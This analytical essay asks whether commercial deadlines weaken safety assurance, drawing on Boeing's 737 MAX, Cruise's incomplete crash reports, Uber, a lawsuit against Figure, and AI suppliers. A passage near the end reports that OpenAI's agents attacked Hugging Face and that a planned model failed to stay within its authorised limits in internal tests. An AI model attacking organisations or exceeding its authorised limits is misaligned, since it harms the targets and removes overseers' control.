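The House Transportation Committee (2020) put production pressure first among the five themes of its report on the Boeing 737 MAX. The committee found several instances in which the desire to meet production goals "jeopardized the safety of the flying public", as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. It also described weakened independence in certification. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA sometimes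 failed to tell it about possible problems, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

Democratic staff wrote the congressional report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*, so some caution is reasonable. But a court has since supported the link between Boeing's deception and the crashes. Prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The victims' families then persuaded Judge Reed O'Connor that the deception had directly harmed the people on board, because honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that would have prevented the crashes. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, describes the case in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

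Boeing was never convicted. It agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 the Justice Department, under a new administration, dropped the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

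The FAA has accused Boeing of similar behaviour more recently. In September 2025 it proposed a $3.1 million fine, partly for interfering with the independence of safety officials, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). In announcing the fine, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with approval duties to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had already judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the allegation is true, it is a clear example of a deadline overriding a safety decision, though the FAA did not link that aircraft to an accident.

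### What Cruise left out

The case of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, is mainly about disclosure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of an unoccupied Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries.

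The next day, Cruise staff met officials and tried to show them the video, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Because of connection problems, some officials may not have seen it clearly. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

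Cruise had commercial targets. California had allowed it to charge for driverless rides at all hours two months earlier, and it was planning to expand into many more cities. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety. But no official finding shows that Cruise cut a particular safety measure to meet a deadline, and the incomplete reports came after the injury, so they can't have caused it.

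The omission could still have prolonged the danger, because regulators who had known about the dragging on 3 October might have acted sooner. California did not suspend Cruise's driverless permits until 24 October, so other cars with the same fault kept driving for 22 days after the crash. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

### The lawsuit against Figure

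An unproven allegation against Figure, the maker of the Helix robots, closely fits the claim that pressure to ship quickly weakens assurance. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure dismissed several of his safety proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns.

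According to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a gash about 6 mm deep in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also says he prepared a safety plan to show two prospective investors, and that the company "gutted" it in the month that a large funding round closed. Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, reports that the round valued Figure at $39 billion.

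Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Public reports mention no ruling or settlement. If the case goes to trial, the court may see both versions of the safety plan and the messages about why it changed. Even if Gruendel is right about everything, a damaged refrigerator shows that a robot can exert dangerous force, but not that changing the plan made an injury more likely.

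| Case | Commercial target | Safety measure cut or overruled | Because of the target? | More risk as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, one operator per car | Shown: more test cars | Shown, though Uber disputes the second person's safety role | Partly shown: Uber gave this reason and a simpler tablet | Shown |
| Uber, emergency braking | Alleged: a smooth ride for the chief executive | Shown | Alleged, but the engineers gave a safety reason | Shown |
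| Boeing, MCAS | Shown: little extra pilot training | Shown: Boeing withheld information from the FAA | Shown, according to the House committee | Shown, according to a judge |
| Cruise, reports to officials | Shown: rapid expansion | Shown: incomplete and false reporting | Not shown | Possible, but only after the injury |
| Figure, safety plan | Shown: large investment and sales plans | Alleged and denied | Alleged and denied | Not shown |

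Boeing is the only case with good evidence for every link from commercial pressure to weaker assurance to deaths, though Uber's removal of the second operator comes close. Commercial pressure can therefore weaken assurance enough to kill people. We can't tell from these cases how often that happens, because they are known only because something went wrong or someone sued. A fair estimate would need records of tests, deadlines and accidents from many similar projects, including those that met tight deadlines and hurt no one, but companies don't publish these records.

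### When safety sells

Commercial pressure can also favour safety. Mantis Robotics advertises the certification of its arm, and Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, reports that NVIDIA wants to play a similar role for the whole industry. An NVIDIA vice president said at a trade show in June 2026 that bringing the company's driving-safety design to robots had taken 18,600 person-years of engineering. This is marketing, but NVIDIA probably wouldn't promote its safety work if its customers didn't care about safety.

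A careful warehouse customer can refuse robots that lack independent evidence that the stopping function works, and its insurer can charge more or decline to insure. The integrator then has to finish its tests to get paid. The customer still has to check what a certificate covers.

Certificates are also harder to sell where no suitable standard exists, as with humanoid robots that work outside fences. Some buyers aren't waiting for a standard, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports large pre-orders for such robots made by Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X.

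Failures can cost companies billions of dollars. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. A recall can also force a company to admit a fault, although Waymo's first school bus recall did not end the violations it was meant to fix.

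Such losses should make executives careful, but the expected cost of a rare accident can still look small next to the cost of delivering late. Suppose the warehouse integrator would pay a penalty of €10,000 a day for the 20 days it needs to finish its trials, or €200,000. It thinks there is a 10% chance the robot has the one-in-1,000 fault, so stopping early adds about 1.3 percentage points to the chance of shipping that fault. If an injury and recall would cost the company €5 million, the added expected loss is only about €66,000, and skipping the trials looks profitable. The accident would have to cost about €15 million for the trials to pay for themselves. Liability and insurance help by raising the accident's cost to the company, but they can't make a company count harm it expects someone else to pay for.

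### Can delay cost lives?

Kalra and Groves (2017) argue in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars could lead to many deaths. They modelled hundreds of possible futures and compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, early release saved more lives under every combination of conditions they tried, and in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

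Human drivers in the United States kill about 1,090 people per 100 billion miles. Self-driving cars that are 10% safer would kill about 981, saving 109 lives for every 100 billion miles of human driving they replace. If they replaced that much driving each year, waiting five years for better cars would lead to 545 more deaths. Releasing the first cars early seems to have no disadvantage, because the better cars would still arrive later.

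Releasing self-driving cars early could lead to more deaths overall if it delays better cars. Cars that are 90% safer would save 981 lives a year at the same mileage. If a bad accident with the early cars turned the public against self-driving and delayed the better ones by a year, more lives would be lost to the delay than the five-year head start had saved. Early release could also bring the better cars sooner, because experience on the road may help developers improve them faster.

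The argument for early release therefore holds when a system is safer than what it replaces, there is good evidence of this, and the release doesn't set back later improvements. Waymo's injury record suggests that keeping its current service off the road would have led to more injuries. That judgement is possible only because Waymo has published its crash and mileage data.

Uber couldn't have argued in 2018 that delay would lead to more deaths. Its cars needed human help about every 13 miles, so they weren't safer than human drivers, and keeping the second operator would not have delayed any benefit to the public. If the 737 MAX had been delayed, airlines would mostly have flown other modern airliners in the meantime, so the delay would have cost money and used more fuel but probably caused few deaths.

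The warehouse robot should be compared with a worker pushing a trolley, who rarely causes a death. If the robots replaced forklifts, the integrator might have a better argument, but it would need the warehouse's accident figures to support it. Even then, the argument wouldn't justify skipping 20 days of trials meant to measure the robot's risk, because it only supports delivering a robot whose risk is known and acceptable.

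### Do model suppliers hurry too?

An integrator also has to keep up with its model supplier's frequent releases. Competition has also weakened at least one supplier's written safety commitment. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it loosened this commitment so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One can argue that a lone pause would only help less careful rivals, and nobody has shown that the change has led to harm.

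Two decisions by OpenAI offer some evidence that pressure to ship quickly does not always weaken assurance. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The training pause followed an incident, so it is weak evidence of how careful OpenAI had been before. Shelving the model is better evidence, because the company gave up a release date because of its own test results.

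Outsiders usually learn about such decisions only when a company announces them or an employee complains. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit against the AI company xAI that resembles the one against Figure. Former engineer Devin Kim claims xAI fired him before he could present safety concerns to its leaders. That claim is also unproven.

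### Did industry pressure delay Europe's rules?

Critics could also point to the EU's postponement of AI-specific duties for machinery. Caroli mentions two explanations for the delay: unfinished standards and industry's demands for simpler rules.

Late standards explain the new dates well enough, but not why the EU also moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where most duties don't apply directly. The EU more likely did that to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, which is a reasonable aim as well as a commercial one. It will be easier to judge whether industry weakened the protection once the Commission adds the replacement duties to the Machinery Regulation. Critics will have a stronger case if those duties are much weaker than the originals or arrive late. So far, nobody has shown that the postponement made any machine more dangerous.

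### Which link does each remedy break?

Independent sign-off is meant to stop a deadline from overriding a safety measure. The person who signs must be able to block delivery, and their pay and promotion must not depend on the delivery date. Uber moved towards this after the crash by setting up a separate safety department, making the operational safety and training teams independent of the development teams, and letting any employee ask for testing to stop.

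Sign-off can fail when the people who sign work for the manufacturer, as happened at Boeing. In a 2016 company survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA reported "undue pressure". Outside assessors are less exposed to sales pressure, but the manufacturer usually chooses and pays them. The warehouse customer could reduce that problem by appointing the assessor.

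Whistleblower protection can help prevent injuries after managers overrule a safety engineer, but only if it works quickly. The email to Uber's managers became public nine months after Herzberg's death. Lawsuits are also slow, and a court could rule on whether Figure fired Gruendel fairly without deciding whether its robots are safe. An engineer who fears for someone's safety needs a confidential way to reach an authority that can inspect the machine immediately.

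Incident reporting makes selective disclosure harder. It comes too late to prevent the first accident, but it can prevent later ones by alerting regulators and other users to the fault. Federal rules required Cruise to report its crash, and it paid penalties for leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Reporting works best when outsiders can check it against recordings that the company can't edit, so the warehouse customer should keep its own copy of the robots' logs.

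Pre-market approval is meant to catch missing safety measures before the public is at risk. When Uber was testing in Arizona, a company could put a self-driving car with an operator on the road without applying for state permission. The NTSB later called for a federal review before automated test vehicles use public roads, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019). A reviewer could have asked Uber what replaced the Volvo's emergency braking and how it kept lone operators alert.

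Regulators approved the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes, so the value of a review depends on how well informed and independent the reviewers are. Review also takes time, and people could die during the delay if the machine would replace something more dangerous. The case for waiting is much stronger for a humanoid robot that works beside people in a factory, because the alternative is usually a human worker.

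Before agreeing on a delivery date, an integrator can write down how many trials it will run and which results will stop delivery. It can also allow only one named person to waive a test, and require that person to record the reason. Neither step requires a new law. If a robot later injures someone, investigators can use these records to check whether the company skipped trials to meet the date.
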